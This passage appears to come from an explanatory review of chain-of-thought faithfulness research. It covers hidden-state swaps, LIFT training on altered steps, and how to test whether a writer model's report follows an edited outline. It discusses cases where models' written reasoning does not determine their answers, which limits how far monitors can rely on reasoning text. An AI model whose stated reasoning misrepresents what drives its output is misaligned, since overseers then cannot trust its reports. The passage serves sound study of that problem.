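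Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane made each change in two ways: by editing the name in the text, and by leaving the text alone but replacing the hidden states at that name with states from a run in which the step had a different result. Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer after 88.2% of the text edits and 76.9% of the hidden-state replacements at their chosen main layer. Replacing hidden states at random positions produced that answer only 11.3% of the time.

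They conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Another explanation is that replacing hidden states understates it, because the layers below the replacement are unchanged and the model can still read the original name there. Even replacing the hidden states of the underlying fact in the prompt, which they treat as the upper limit, changed the answer in only 83% of cases, fewer than the text edits did. They also point out that a text edit is visible to the model in a way that a changed hidden state isn't.

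For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate for replaced hidden states fell from 68% with two relations to 30% with six, whereas the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. Here, harder problems made the weaker model's answers depend less on its stated steps, the opposite of Jia and Mu's pattern. The tasks may explain the difference. Jia and Mu's easier questions often had a shortcut to the answer, but with made-up names the model has to find each link in the prompt, and a weak model can lose track of those links.

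### Training models to depend on their steps

Researchers have also used changed steps as training material. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replaced a step with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measured how much less likely the original answer became:

score of a step = log p(answer | original reasoning) − log p(answer | reasoning after the replacement)

A score of 0 means that the replacement made no difference. They discarded cases with low scores, where the model had usually ignored or corrected the replacement, and cases with very high scores, where the text had usually stopped making sense. They added the correct answer to some of the remaining cases, then trained the model to reproduce what it had written after the replacement.

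The average score rose for all three models on all three sets of questions. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B's score rose from 1.16 to 1.71, which means that replacing a step made the original answer about three times less likely before training and between five and six times less likely afterwards. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, and the published margins of error don't overlap.

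It is also unclear whether the models learned to depend on good reasoning or became easier to derail. Most of the training examples were cases in which an irrelevant fact had thrown the model off, and the main score is higher when that happens. The best evidence for the method is that cutting the reasoning short, which wasn't part of the training, also lowered the probability of the answer more than it had before training. Equivalent training would be a poor choice for plans, because an editor wants the text to follow sensible changes to the plan, and a model whose text gets worse after senseless changes may not do that. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, finds that no current method reliably improves faithfulness across more comprehensive measures.

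### The three outcomes in an edited outline

Suppose a museum asks for a report on falling visitor numbers and supplies a survey in which most former visitors blame ticket prices. The model's outline has three items:

1. How far visitor numbers have fallen
2. The main cause: higher ticket prices
3. What the museum should do

An editor changes the cause to "the closure of the bus route". The reports could then look like this:

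| Outcome | Cause given in the report | Remedy | Message to the editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Ticket prices | Cheaper tickets | None |
| Corrected | Ticket prices | Cheaper tickets | "The survey points to prices, so I have kept that explanation." |
| Carried forward in one section | The bus route | Cheaper tickets | None |
| Carried forward throughout | The bus route | A shuttle bus | None |

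The first two rows differ only in the message, so a fair test has to allow objections, as with edited rubrics. The report isn't a suitable place for them because its readers have never seen the outline.

Most tests of reasoning have no counterpart to the third row, because a single final answer can't show that an edit changed one part of a text but not another. An evaluator who checked only the edited item would count this report as a success, even though its remedy no longer fits its diagnosis. The evaluator therefore has to measure the edit response for the remedy separately.

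As with rubrics and code traces, whether the model should carry a change forward depends on the edit. The museum's survey is a reason not to carry this one forward. But if the editor had only moved the remedy to the front of the report, there would be nothing to correct, and ignoring the edit would be a failure.

### Where the comparison holds

In both cases, the model can work directly from the prompt, because the question stays in the context along with the reasoning, as the request does with the outline. A model can rely heavily on the prompt. On school arithmetic, Gemma ignored 94.5% of the changes and still got the right answer, according to Jia and Mu's labels. The capable model that bypassed edited code traces could also work directly from its prompt.

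Matching answers are weak evidence that a model relied on its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues count an answer as reliant on the reasoning if the model gives the same answer with and without a final explanation. By that measure, QwQ-32B had the highest rate of reliance on the hard questions, at 84%. But when the conclusion of its reasoning was altered, it gave the answer that matched the new conclusion in only 20% of cases, the lowest rate of the six models. It may have been following the unaltered part of its reasoning, or it may have answered directly from the question, both with and without the explanation.

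A correct answer is no better as evidence that a model relied on its written reasoning. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Gemma solved 99% of a set of logic puzzles, yet corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the correct answer. Similarity between hidden states can also mislead. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke models' hidden states into components and compared those active when a model answered directly with those active after it had reasoned. When the overlap was above the median, the shared components had a 54% chance of having an above-median effect on the answer, compared with a base rate of 50%.

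In both cases, omissions are also harder to detect than contradictions. Someone who reads "the main cause was the bus route" in an outline and "the main cause was ticket prices" in the report can see the conflict. If an unmentioned remark about the head teacher's preference influenced a recommendation, the reader can't tell from the text. Hint tests avoid this problem by adding a known influence to the prompt, but they can only detect influences that someone thought to add.

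### Where it breaks down

A model can use its reasoning to do computation that the answer needs. In the tests by Swaroop and colleagues, Qwen3-8B solved 17% of the GSM8K problems when it had to answer immediately and 90% when it could reason first. A writer model rarely needs its outline in this way, because most plans select one text from many that the model could have written anyway. The model that learned to write science news without plans scored almost as well as the one that planned.

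Deletion is more informative for reasoning than for plans. If a model can't solve a problem without its written steps, removing them ruins the answer, which is evidence that the model was using them. If its outline is removed, the model usually still writes a competent text in its default form. Jia and Mu's main finding may also not carry over to plans, because a hard sum can force a model to use its written steps, but a difficult report doesn't force it to use the outline unless the outline contains the difficult part.

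Some plans contain reasoning. The outline item "spending was £400 over budget", for example, records the result of a calculation, and the maths preplans were close enough to reasoning that giving one model a preplan from another problem halved its score. The tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness apply to such plans almost unchanged.

The other difference is that the text that follows a plan is usually much longer than the answer that follows a chain of thought. An answer of "B" is compatible with many chains of thought, good and bad. With four options, a model that reacts to an edit by switching to another answer at random will pick the intended one a third of the time. A report written from twelve outline items allows twelve comparisons, which can show where the report left the plan and whether it returned. But the longer text is harder to score, because a program can compare two letters,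 whereas someone has to decide whether three paragraphs about bus timetables amount to blaming the bus route.
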